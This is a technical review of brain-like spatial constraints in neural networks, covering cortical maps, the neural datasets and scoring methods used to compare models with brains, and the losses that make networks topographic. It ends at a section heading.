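# Brain-like constraints in neural networks, and the limits of scoring models against neural data

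## Cortical maps, neural networks and brain scores

Brain-like constraints are properties of the brain that researchers build into artificial neural networks. Most of these researchers want better models of the brain, and some also hope for better machines. The property they have studied most is topography, in which nearby neurons in the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) respond to similar things. The cortical areas for sight, hearing, touch and movement have topographic maps, but ordinary neural networks have almost nothing like them.

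Researchers test whether a constraint has made a network more brain-like by showing the same images to the network and to a monkey or a person, then calculating how closely the two sets of responses agree. This agreement is now used as a score, with public rankings, but neuroscientists disagree about what a high score proves. Most of the maps and scores in this literature come from primate vision.

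### The ventral stream and its maps

The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. It begins at the back of the brain in primary visual cortex (V1) and runs through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT) in monkeys, or to its counterpart in humans, ventral temporal cortex (VTC).

A V1 neuron responds to an edge of a particular orientation in one small part of the view, and its response weakens when the edge moves or turns. An object can be identified from activity in IT despite large changes in its position, size and pose. V4, the main cortical input to IT, lies in between. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared V4 and IT by training simple classifiers on recordings from macaque monkeys. When objects had a fixed position, size and orientation, classifiers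 trained on V4 recordings separated eight categories, such as faces, cars and chairs, as accurately as those trained on IT recordings. When these properties varied widely, the V4 classifiers were much less accurate than the IT classifiers.

V1 contains several maps on one sheet of cortex. The coarsest is retinotopy, in which neighbouring points in the visual field drive neighbouring points in cortex. Within that layout, preferred orientation changes smoothly from neuron to neuron and, in the macaque, repeats roughly every millimetre. The smoothness breaks down at isolated points called pinwheels, where patches for all the orientations meet. Macaque V1 has about 3.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, a figure that Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) use as a target for their model in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*. V1 also has a map of spatial frequency (how fine or coarse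 a pattern of stripes is) and small blobs of neurons that respond to colour.

In the higher visual areas IT and VTC, neurons that respond more strongly to one category than to others cluster in patches. There are patches for faces, places, bodies and limbs, and written words. Their number, their size and how they relate to one another are fairly consistent across people. Margalit and colleagues scored the overlap between categories on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means that selectivity for one category perfectly predicts selectivity for the other. In eight people, faces and bodies scored between 0.66 and 0.72, and faces and places between 0.40 and 0.45.

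Researchers find the patches with a localizer, a standard comparison of responses to different stimuli. One common set has five categories (faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects), each with two subcategories of 144 images. For each point in cortex, the analyst takes the mean response to one category, subtracts the mean response to the others, and divides by the standard error of that difference. Points above a threshold count as selective, and a large enough connected group of them counts as a patch. The boundaries therefore depend partly on the threshold, so Margalit and colleagues redrew the human patches with the contrasts and thresholds they applied to their models instead of using the published outlines.

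### Units, layers and the missing map

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Each layer takes its input from the layer before. Most networks in this field are convolutional, which means that a layer applies a set of small filters, each a pattern of weights, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different places.

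During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights little by little to reduce an objective, a number that is low when the network does what its designers want. For object categorisation, the objective is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual training set is ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. Self-supervised objectives do not use labels. In SimCLR, a widely used example, the network receives two altered versions of each photograph and is trained to respond similarly to those two and differently to the other photographs. Animals do not grow up with a thousand category labels, so many neuroscientists find self-supervision the more plausible model of visual learning.

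A convolutional layer has a form of retinotopy, because its grids follow the layout of the image. But each grid position may have several hundred units, one for each filter, and their order is arbitrary, so adjacent filters are no closer in space than any others. Swapping the third and fortieth filters, and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Margalit and colleagues accordingly describe standard networks as having no spatial structure within an area beyond retinotopy.

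A network of this kind makes no predictions about pinwheels or patches, because its units have no positions. To make such predictions, it needs units placed on a simulated sheet, and training or wiring that makes nearby units respond similarly. A network with both features is called a topographic model.

### Recording from brains

The data come mainly from electrodes and from functional MRI (fMRI), and each has a different blind spot.

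Electrode arrays sit in the cortex and pick up electrical spikes from one neuron, or a handful, near each tip. Majaj and colleagues published a much-used set of these recordings in 2015, from two macaques with three arrays each, one in V4 and two in IT. The monkeys viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures, each showing a computer-generated object on an unrelated natural background. Each picture appeared about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The analysis uses the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The recordings have excellent timing and reliability, but they cover only 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

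fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by seconds. It covers the whole brain and works on people. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains many thousands of neurons. Category patches are large enough to show up at this scale, but orientation maps are much harder to resolve. Margalit and colleagues had no human data fine enough, so they had to compare their model of human vision with macaque V1.

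Studies of topographic models most often use the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022) describe in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 scanning sessions spread across a year. Together, they saw 70,566 distinct images. The voxels measured 1.8 millimetres on a side. The design called for three showings of each photograph, and on every trial participants reported whether they had seen the picture before. The dataset also includes localizer and retinotopy scans, so researchers can outline each person's visual areas and patches independently of the main experiment.

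Allen and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for noise, the dataset is about 22 times the size of BOLD5000, the next largest of its type. This is partly because they screened 14 volunteers and kept the eight with the best data, judged by signal strength, task performance and how still they held their heads. All eight were also meant to see a shared set of 1,000 images, but four could not complete every session. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (2023) reports that everyone saw 907 of the shared images at least once and 515 of them three times. Researchers often use those 515 as the test set.

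### Linear predictivity

The most common score is linear predictivity, which measures how well a weighted sum of model units predicts a neuron's or voxel's responses to images not used to fit the weights.

1. Show the same images to the brain and to the network. For one layer of the network, write the responses as a table *X* with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Write the responses of one voxel or neuron as a column *y*.
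2. Set some of the images aside for testing.
3. On the remaining images, find weights *w* that make *Xw* close to *y*.
4. Apply those weights to the network's responses to the test images, and correlate the predictions with what the voxel or neuron actually did.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, the best score that the reliability of the recordings allows. Repeat for every voxel or neuron and take the median or the mean.

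The third step runs into a difficulty, because a layer can have far more units than there are images. Ordinary regression can then fit the training responses perfectly, noise included, and predict new ones badly. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights. It minimises

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *k*‖*w*‖²

and the solution is

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *kI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *k* sets the strength of the charge. At *k* = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as *k* grows the weights shrink towards zero. Analysts choose *k* by trying out a range of values on held-out parts of the training data. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, for instance, tried 19 values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹. They also used the training images to decide which layer of each network to compare with which brain area, a choice that would inflate the score if they made it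 on the test images.

Research groups compute brain scores differently, so scores from two papers can seldom be compared without checking the methods. Some groups prefer partial least squares, a related regression that first compresses the units into a few combinations. Some report the share of variance explained, while others report a correlation.

The noise ceiling exists because a neuron or voxel responds differently each time the same picture is shown, and no model can predict the noise. One way to estimate the ceiling is to split the repeats of each image into halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the two sets of averages. The standard Spearman–Brown correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), then allows for each half containing only half the trials. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, Allen and colleagues put the ceiling at 36 per cent of the variance in a typical voxel of visual cortex,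 which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.60. If a model's predictions correlate with such a voxel at 0.45, its corrected score can legitimately be reported as 75 per cent, using correlation (0.45/0.60), or 56 per cent, using variance explained (0.2025/0.36).

Another benchmark is how well one brain predicts another. Höfling and colleagues compute this in two ways, by predicting one person's data from the average of all the others and by predicting it from one other person's. The repeat-based ceiling measures how much signal the recording contains, while the comparison between people measures how much of that signal different brains share. Arguably, a general model of vision should only have to match the shared signal.

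Linear predictivity misses many differences between a network and the brain. The regression can combine any of a layer's units to predict a neuron's response, so the layer can score well even if none of its units behaves like that neuron. The test also only measures how well the network predicts the brain, so network features with no counterpart in the brain barely lower the score, since the regression can give them weights near zero.

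### Representational similarity and one-to-one mapping

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain area without fitting weights. For every pair of images, the analyst calculates how differently the brain area responds to the two, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. With 92 images, this gives a table of 4,186 dissimilarities. The analyst makes a second table from the responses of a model layer, and the score is the correlation between the two tables.

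Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose RSA because their models had from 99 units to 2.9 million, and a reliable regression from so many units to hundreds of brain responses would have needed a second, larger set of images. RSA needs only one set and no fitting, but it assumes that the sampled voxels or neurons preserve the geometry of the whole population's responses. It also doesn't show what individual units do.

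One-to-one mapping is stricter than either because it doesn't allow units to be combined to improve a poor match. In the version that Margalit and colleagues used, an algorithm pairs individual units in a layer with individual voxels to maximize the average correlation on the training images. The score is the correlation of those pairs on the 515 shared test images, divided by each voxel's noise ceiling. This mapping may be too strict, though, because a voxel pools thousands of neurons and there is no strong reason to expect one model unit to behave like that pool.

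A simple example shows how much the three measures can disagree. Suppose a brain has two neurons with independent, equally variable responses *f* and *g*, and a model has two units that respond *f* + *g* and *f* − *g*. Linear predictivity is perfect, because regression recovers *f* exactly as half the sum of the two units, and *g* as half their difference. RSA is also perfect if it uses straight-line distances, because every distance in the model is the brain's distance multiplied by the same factor. But the best one-to-one pairing gives a correlation of only 0.71. If the model's units instead respond *f* and *g*/10, the one-to-one match is perfect, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, and regression does nearly as well. RSA then gives a poor match, because *g* hardly affects the model's distances.

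All three measures also do not depend on the positions of units, so randomly rearranging a topographic model's units on the simulated sheet leaves every score unchanged. If a spatial constraint raises a score, it must therefore have changed what the units respond to. Testing whether the map itself looks like cortex requires separate measures, such as pinwheel density or the number of patches.

### From a finding in 2014 to Brain-Score

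Regression of this kind was already an established way to model V1, but it had little success in V4 and IT until Yamins and colleagues tried it with networks built for a task. They generated about 6,000 small convolutional networks, some at random, some by searching for accuracy at sorting pictures into categories, and some by searching for a good fit to IT itself. In each group, the networks that categorised better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy. The best networks from the search for accuracy predicted IT as well as the best from the search that used IT data.

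The team then built a larger, four-layer network that matched the accuracy of the IT recordings on the same task. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly double the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. Only the final regression weights were fitted to neural data. Because IT responses partly reflect category, Yamins and colleagues also tested whether any good categoriser would predict them as well. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted IT considerably worse than the network did.

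Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached a similar result by RSA in the same year. They compared 37 model representations with fMRI from human IT and cell recordings from monkey IT. The closest match was a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, but none of its layers reached the noise ceiling for human IT. They reached it only after reweighting the layers and adding features that separated animate from inanimate things, and faces and bodies from everything else. They suggested that an IT-like representation may depend on training with labels. That suggestion has not held up well. The unsupervised models they tested were mostly older, shallower designs, and according to Margalit and colleagues, modern self-supervised networks predict neural responses about as well as supervised ones.

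Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced Brain-Score, a public platform for ranking the dozens of deep networks then available. It runs each submitted model through a fixed set of tests. The first version averaged three scores. Two were linear predictivity for V4 and for IT, on the recordings from Majaj and colleagues. The third was behavioural: 1,472 people had seen pictures for a tenth of a second each and chosen which of two objects each picture had shown, and the score measured how closely a model's pattern of difficulty across images matched theirs. Because people make mistakes, a network with perfect accuracy would not get a perfect score on this test. Schrimpf and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to score higher on Brain-Score, but that the relation weakened among networks above about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

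Two years later, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues set out the wider ambition in an essay, *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020). They argue that vision research had split into small problems, each with its own data and its own model, and that nobody was checking whether one model could account for all the results together. They propose gathering experiments from many laboratories and testing every model on every one. They define a benchmark as a dataset together with the steps for repeating the experiment on a model and a fixed rule for comparing the outcomes. A model must accept images as input, consist of parts that approximate neurons, specify which of its layers stands for which brain area, and be able to attempt the tasks that human and animal subjects perform.

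The overall score weights all benchmarks equally because any other weighting seemed arbitrary at the time. Six benchmarks were live in 2020, with 23 more in preparation, and Schrimpf and colleagues considered six far too few. They also foresaw that modellers might tune their networks to the tests, so they proposed limiting how often anyone could see a test score, checking models on held-out data, and steadily adding new benchmarks. Finally, they argued that a model that had "overfitted" enough benchmarks and still predicted the newest one would be a success. That holds only if the benchmarks keep covering new kinds of evidence, and the platform depends on volunteers to contribute such benchmarks.

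The essay mentions topography twice, first in a list of things a modeller might add to a network and later as an open question: "Does topography improve behavioral match?" A benchmark can measure the effect of such a change once somebody has made it, but Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not show which change to try next.

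## Why and how to impose a spatial constraint

### The wiring-cost argument

The usual explanation for cortical maps is that they shorten the brain's wiring. The fibres that carry signals between neurons take up space and use energy, so a brain that does the same work with shorter fibres can be smaller, lighter and more energy-efficient. Neurons that work together should therefore lie close together.

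Suppose four neurons sit in a row, one step apart. Two respond to faces (F) and two to places (P), and each is connected to the other neuron of its type. The two connections have a total length of two steps in the order FFPP and four steps in the order FPFP. Both layouts compute the same thing, but FPFP uses twice as much wire.

In 2001 Koulakov and Chklovskii showed that a simple mathematical model could reproduce the orientation maps of V1 by minimising wire length. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, applied the idea to deep networks, and many later topographic models start from the same argument.

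Real brains do not minimise wiring outright. Most of their connections are short, but they keep a small and important set of long ones. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Kaiser and Hilgetag on this point: the wiring of biological networks costs more than the cheapest possible arrangement but much less than the dearest. The theory is therefore about a trade-off, and modellers usually write it as a sum:

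total loss = task loss + *α* × spatial loss

The task loss is the ordinary training objective, such as categorising photographs or predicting the next word. The spatial loss is high when the units are poorly ordered on the simulated sheet, and the spatial weight *α* sets how much this loss counts in training. At *α* = 0, the network trains on the task loss alone.

The wiring-cost argument does not give a value for *α*, so researchers find one by trial. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) chose 2.5 for their topographic language model after an extensive search, because lower values produced too little topography and higher ones harmed language performance. Margalit and colleagues chose 0.25 for their vision model by comparing its responses and maps with cortical data. The model's good match with cortex is therefore partly a result of fitting *α* to such data, although several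 different measures gave roughly the same value.

### Other explanations for maps

The visual system is partly organised before an animal has seen anything. Margalit and colleagues cite evidence that, in primates and other mammals, this organisation comes from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina early in development. A map might simply reflect how the tissue grew, with short wiring as a side effect.

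Other theorists start from the input and suggest that a system might develop maps by learning the regularities in natural images. In *Contrastive Topographic Models*, Osindero (2004) trained probabilistic models to capture the statistics of natural images, under some constraints taken from biology. The trained models reproduced many properties of V1 neurons and V1 maps, at least qualitatively.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) give evidence against a simple version of this view in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. They built the All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN), in which each unit has its own place on a sheet and can learn its own features. When they trained it to categorise natural images without a spatial loss, no orientation map formed, so image statistics and a recognition task alone were not enough in this test. They tested only two networks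 trained this way and one learning method, so a different learning rule might still produce a map from the same images.

Doshi and Konkle (2023) argue in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* that the visual system has a single space of features, good for telling all kinds of objects apart, and that the cortex lays this space out smoothly on a flat surface. Faces share many features, so they occupy one region of the space and end up in one region of the surface. Another tradition treats the face and place patches as separate modules, each with its own specialised machinery. Doshi and Konkle's account still needs something to make the layout smooth, which could be wiring cost.

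Maps may do nothing for perception. If the positions of an animal's neurons were scrambled but they kept all their connections, over longer fibres, the animal would in principle see just as well, apart from any delays. This is compatible with the argument that maps save resources by shortening the wiring between neurons.

According to *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026), pinwheels do have a function. Neurons in MT, a visual area, prefer particular directions of motion, and all the directions meet at a pinwheel. Every small neighbourhood around a pinwheel therefore contains neurons for the full 360 degrees, so MT can detect motion in any direction in every part of the view. But a random mixture of neurons would also give full local coverage. Pinwheels are needed only if the map must also be smooth, so the argument explains why a smooth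 map has pinwheels better than it explains why the map is smooth.

These explanations can all be partly right. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, favour wiring cost as a general principle, but expect developmental gradients, input statistics, inborn patterns of connection and learning dynamics to contribute too. They acknowledge that their model cannot separate these influences.

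### What researchers hope to gain

Researchers build most topographic models to explain the cortex. If a network develops pinwheels or face patches under a general pressure for neighbouring units to be alike, the brain may not need a dedicated mechanism for each kind of map. These researchers can tolerate some loss of accuracy, since the brain's own layout may cause a similar loss.

Other researchers impose a spatial constraint for engineering reasons. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) want models with more compact representations that still work after many of their weights are removed. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) are interested in robustness. When neighbouring units carry overlapping information, one can make up for damage to another.

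Truong and Hasson also present a good argument against imposing a spatial constraint. Overlapping units use up capacity that could have gone to new features, and machine-learning researchers have often improved accuracy by making units less correlated. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, penalizes the kind of redundancy that topography encourages. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a spatial constraint helps or harms a network.

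A third group wants networks that people can understand. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, observe that the brain is in one respect easier to read than a deep network, because its functions have locations. If a language model's units lay on a sheet in a meaningful order, a person could see from a picture of the sheet which regions respond to, say, sentences about living things. A compact region is also convenient for an experimenter to switch off or drive. AlKhamissi and colleagues make use of this, although they note that a localizer can also find the relevant units in an ordinary network, wherever they are.

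Some researchers extend this hope to safety. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) survey ways neuroscience might help with robustness (coping safely with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what its designers intended) and assurance (being able to check that it is working as intended). They argue that the brain is worth studying as a model for safe machines because people generalise well to unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. But humans also wage war, hold biases and are easy to manipulate, so they propose copying only useful properties, such as robust perception.

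Copying only some of the brain's properties requires knowing which ones matter, and Mineault and colleagues concede that this is very hard to forecast. Their summary table lists eight proposals, including simulating sensory systems and fine-tuning on brain recordings, but topography is not among them. A spatial layout could contribute to safety only indirectly, by making a network more robust or easier to inspect.

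### Making long connections expensive or impossible

The most direct way to apply the wiring-cost argument is to charge for wire. Jacobs and Jordan did this in 1992 with small, fully connected networks. They gave each unit a position and, as Truong and Hasson describe the method, penalised each weight in proportion to the distance it spanned. In its simplest form the penalty is

spatial loss = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ |*w*ᵢⱼ|

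where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units *i* and *j*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all connections. A strong connection across the whole sheet costs the most, so training moves the network's weight onto short connections. Adjacent units then draw on much the same inputs, and in these small networks they came to respond to similar things.

A distance penalty also affects the network's overall structure. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, networks became steadily more modular as the penalty grew, meaning they split into groups with many connections within them and few between them.

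The Interactive Topographic Network, a model of IT, brought the distance penalty to modern networks trained on large sets of photographs. It has three successive areas, each a square grid of units, and its penalty grows with the square of a connection's length, so long connections are penalized disproportionately. In this model, the penalty alone was not enough to produce a map. Clear patches for faces, objects and places appeared only when the model also included constraints based on real neurons. The most important was that connections from one area to the next must be excitatory, so that activity in a unit can only raise activity in the units it connects to in the next area.

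The sign of a connection's weight matters. Suppose that two neighbouring units each receive one short connection from the same input, one with a weight of +1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their wiring is as short as possible, but their responses are opposites. Requiring all weights to be positive pushes neighbours with the same inputs towards the same responses.

A designer can also leave out long connections instead of penalizing them. Binhuraib and colleagues do this in the Topoformer, a version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, the network multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results, so the order of the entries has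 no meaning.

The Topoformer arranges the entries of the query and of the key on two matching grids. Each key entry is then multiplied by the sum of a circular pool of query entries around the same location, instead of by one query entry alone. Binhuraib and colleagues call this spatial querying. A second change, spatial reweighting, restricts the layer that processes the result, so that each output unit receives connections only from units near its own position. With both changes the attention formula is

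softmax(*QMK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V W*ₗₒ꜀ₐₗ

where *Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, *V* holds the values (the information that tokens pass on), *d*ₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The new parts are *M*, a table of ones and zeros that marks the pools, and *W*ₗₒ꜀ₐₗ, the weights of the restricted layer. In an ordinary transformer *M* is absent and any unit can connect to any other.

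Binhuraib and colleagues also had to start the local weights at large positive values to get a strong map, which is consistent with experience with the Interactive Topographic Network. In their method, the radius of the pools and connections sets the strength of the constraint, rather than a spatial weight *α*, and training cannot weaken the constraint to improve task performance.

### Losses that compare responses

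Most recent models do not constrain the connections and require only that nearby units respond similarly. Lee and DiCarlo introduced this approach in deep networks. They gave the units of one late layer random positions on a sheet and trained the network to categorise photographs, while penalising it when the similarity between two units' responses differed from a target set by the distance between them. The target was a curve fitted to recordings from macaque IT.

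Margalit and colleagues write an early loss of this kind, which they call the absolute loss, as

SL_abs = (1/*P*) Σ |*r*ₚ − *d*ₚ|

Here *P* is the number of pairs of units. For each pair *p*, *r*ₚ is the correlation between the two units' responses across a batch of images, and *d*ₚ is their inverse distance, 1/(distance + 1), which is larger for closer pairs. The loss is zero only if every pair's correlation equals that pair's inverse distance.

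This causes trouble on small sheets. If all the units lie close together, every inverse distance is close to 1, and the loss falls only when all the units respond almost identically. Margalit and colleagues saw this in layers with short distances and replaced the absolute loss with a relative one. In the form that Rathi and colleagues use, it is

SL_rel = ½ (1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

where *r* is now the list of response correlations for all the pairs, *d* is the matching list of inverse distances, and corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. The ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1. Margalit and colleagues leave it out, so their loss runs from 0 to 2, which is one reason why values of *α* from different papers are not comparable.

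Three units in a row, one step apart, are enough to show how it works. Consider two possible sets of responses, A and B.

| Pair of units | Distance | Inverse distance | Correlation in A | Correlation in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In A, neighbouring units are more alike than the two end units. The correlations increase linearly with the inverse distances, so corr(*r*, *d*) = 1 and the loss is ½(1 − 1) = 0. In B, the two end units are as alike as units 1 and 2, while units 2 and 3 are less alike even though they are neighbours. This gives corr(*r*, *d*) = −0.5 and a loss of ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

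We can repair B either by retraining the units so that their responses match their positions or by moving the units. Unit 1 resembles both of the others, so moving it to the middle gives the same pattern as A and a loss of 0 without changing any responses. Topographic models generally fix the positions before the main training begins, so that training can reduce the spatial loss only by changing what the units respond to.

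The example also shows how the two losses differ. The absolute loss for A is about 0.22, because the correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 differ from their targets of 0.5 and 0.33. If the whole row shrank to a tenth of its length, the absolute loss would reach 0 only with correlations of 0.91 between neighbours and 0.83 between the ends, so all three units would be near copies of one another. The relative loss would stay at 0 for the original responses.

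Because of that flexibility, correlations of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.40 would also give a relative loss of 0, even though the neighbours are hardly more alike than the ends. A low relative loss shows that similarity falls with distance in the right pattern, but researchers have to measure separately whether it falls steeply enough to make a visible map.

Comparing all pairs of units is slow. Each layer of TopoLM has 784 units on a 28-by-28 grid, which makes 306,936 pairs. For each batch of text, Rathi and colleagues pick five small neighbourhoods at random and average the loss over them. Each neighbourhood reaches five steps from its centre, so a full one has 121 units and 7,260 pairs. Margalit and colleagues also work within neighbourhoods. They based the width on how far sideways connections reach in macaque cortex, scaled up for humans.

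Truong and Hasson object to losses that match similarity to distance across a whole sheet of units. Such a loss rewards different responses in distant units as well as similar responses in nearby ones, so compact clusters are an expected result of the training. Their own loss compares each unit only with its immediate neighbours, up to eight, and takes 1 minus the correlation for each pair. TopoLM's random neighbourhoods partly address the objection, because the loss excludes pairs more than ten steps apart. But none of these losses specifies faces or any other category, so a cluster that prefers faces is still evidence about what the network has learned.

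Later models apply the relative approach to new kinds of network. *TDSNNs* (2025) uses it in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. One term of the loss compares the firing rates of nearby units over a long period, and another compares their responses from moment to moment. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a smoothness loss to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that handles video, sound and text. Earlier models had a separate sheet for each layer, but theirs joins all the layers into a single sheet, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them, so that the loss also acts across the borders between layers. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,500 videos, using a task loss that kept its outputs close to the original model's.

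### Losses that compare weights

Neighbours can also be made alike by giving them similar weights. The All-TNN of Lu and colleagues compares each unit's incoming weights with those of two neighbours, one to the side and one below:

SL = Σ over layers of (*α*/*N*) Σ ½ [*D*(*w*ᵢ,ⱼ , *w*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁) + *D*(*w*ᵢ,ⱼ , *w*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)]

Here *w*ᵢ,ⱼ is the list of weights into the unit at row *i* and column *j*, *N* is the number of units in the layer, and *D* is the cosine distance, which does not depend on the overall strength of the weights. It is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Truong and Hasson's weight-based loss is similar but uses straight-line distance and includes all the adjacent units.

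A loss on weights and a loss on responses constrain a network differently. Two units with the same inputs and the same weights must respond identically, but units with different weights can also respond alike if their inputs are correlated. In the All-TNN, units that receive input from different parts of the image can have the same weights, so they detect the same feature in different places and may respond very differently to the same photograph. Truong and Hasson trained otherwise identical networks with the two kinds of loss and found that they learned noticeably different representations.

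Deb and colleagues designed a third weight-based loss, TopoLoss, which compares the whole sheet with a blurred copy of itself. They first arrange a layer's units in a rectangle that is as close to square as possible. Each unit has one weight for every input, so the weights form a stack of flat maps, each showing the weights from one input to all the units. To blur a map, they shrink it by a factor of three in each direction and enlarge it again, which removes fine detail. The loss is

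*L*_topo = −(1/*N*) Σ (*C*ᵢ · *C*ᵢ′) / (‖*C*ᵢ‖ ‖*C*ᵢ′‖)

where *C*ᵢ is one of the *N* maps, *C*ᵢ′ is its blurred copy, and the fraction is the cosine similarity between them. A map that already varies smoothly hardly changes when blurred, so its similarity is close to 1 and its contribution to the loss is close to the minimum of −1. A map that flips between positive and negative from one unit to the next blurs away almost to nothing and bears little resemblance to its copy. The total objective adds *τ* times this loss to the task loss, where *τ* is the spatial weight under another name.

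Deb and colleagues justify the blurring by analogy with synaptic pruning, in which the developing brain forms too many connections and then removes the less useful ones. The analogy is loose, because TopoLoss removes no weights and suppresses sharp differences between neighbours whether or not they are useful. The method's practical advantages are clearer, since it works for both convolutional networks and transformers and does not require computing correlations between responses.

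### Fitting a map to a finished network

A self-organizing map, a method Kohonen developed in the early 1980s, can be fitted to a network that has already been trained. Doshi and Konkle fitted one to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The responses of AlexNet's second-to-last layer represent each image as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Doshi and Konkle made a new sheet of 20 by 20 units, gave each unit a point in the same space, and repeatedly adjusted those points.

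1. Present an image and find the map unit whose point lies closest to the image's point. This unit is the winner.
2. Move the winner's point a little towards the image.
3. Move the points of units near the winner on the sheet in the same direction, but by less the further away they are.

Each unit *u* moves its point *m*ᵤ by *ε h*(*u*) (*x* − *m*ᵤ), where *x* is the image's point, *ε* is the step size, and *h*(*u*) is 1 for the winner and shrinks with distance from it. After many passes through 50,000 photographs, neighbouring units on the sheet have similar points, and together the units cover the parts of the space where natural images fall.

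AlexNet itself does not change at any stage. Deb and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the network cannot become more compact or efficient if its representation stays the same. Doshi and Konkle see it as an advantage, because any order on their sheet must already have been implicit in AlexNet's features, which is the claim they want to test. They do not offer the procedure as an account of how the cortex develops.

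### Shared weights

Spatial losses are hard to satisfy in convolutional networks because all the units that use one filter share its weights. A training step that makes one unit more like its neighbour also changes the others across the sheet, and may make them less like their own neighbours. Margalit and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that, with an arbitrary arrangement of units, any set of weights would make neighbouring units similar everywhere on the sheet.

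Their solution is to find a workable arrangement in advance:

1. Train the network on the task alone.
2. Give every unit a rough position on its layer's sheet according to the part of the image it responds to.
3. Pick a small neighbourhood at random and measure how its units respond to striped patterns. Swap two of the units, and undo the swap if it makes the spatial loss worse. Try 500 swaps, then move to another neighbourhood, 10,000 times in all.
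4. Fix the positions permanently.
5. Reset all the weights to random values.
6. Train the network again, this time with both the task loss and the spatial loss.

Margalit and colleagues chose striped patterns because the waves that cross the retina before birth are also edge-like. The procedure is still hard to interpret as a model of development. Resetting the weights erases what the first network learned but keeps the positions that its responses helped to choose, whereas a brain does not learn to see, use the result to position its neurons, and then learn to see again. Margalit and colleagues themselves describe weight sharing as biologically implausible. *TDSNNs* nevertheless takes the same approach, optimising the positions before training.

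Deb and colleagues avoid the conflict by placing filters on the sheet instead of units. Each filter has one position, however many places in the image it covers, so a change to its weights has to suit only one set of neighbours. But the sheet then has no retinotopy, so it cannot reproduce a V1 map with both retinotopy and orientation on one surface.

Lu and colleagues abandon weight sharing. Every unit in the All-TNN has its own weights, as every neuron does, and the spatial loss can act on each unit separately. This is the most natural solution, but it requires many more weights. A layer of 64 filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 1,728 weights with sharing, but about 21.7 million without it on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Lu and colleagues had the resources to train only two of their control networks without the spatial loss, and Deb and colleagues note that nobody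 had yet scaled the All-TNN up to ImageNet.

Transformers do not share weights across a sheet in this way, but they have a different problem. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the network, so a pattern that satisfies the spatial loss in one layer can carry over to all the others. Rathi and colleagues found this in their model and stopped it by shuffling the positions separately for each layer, so that a pattern smooth on one sheet is scrambled on the next.

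### Smoothness as a stand-in for wiring cost

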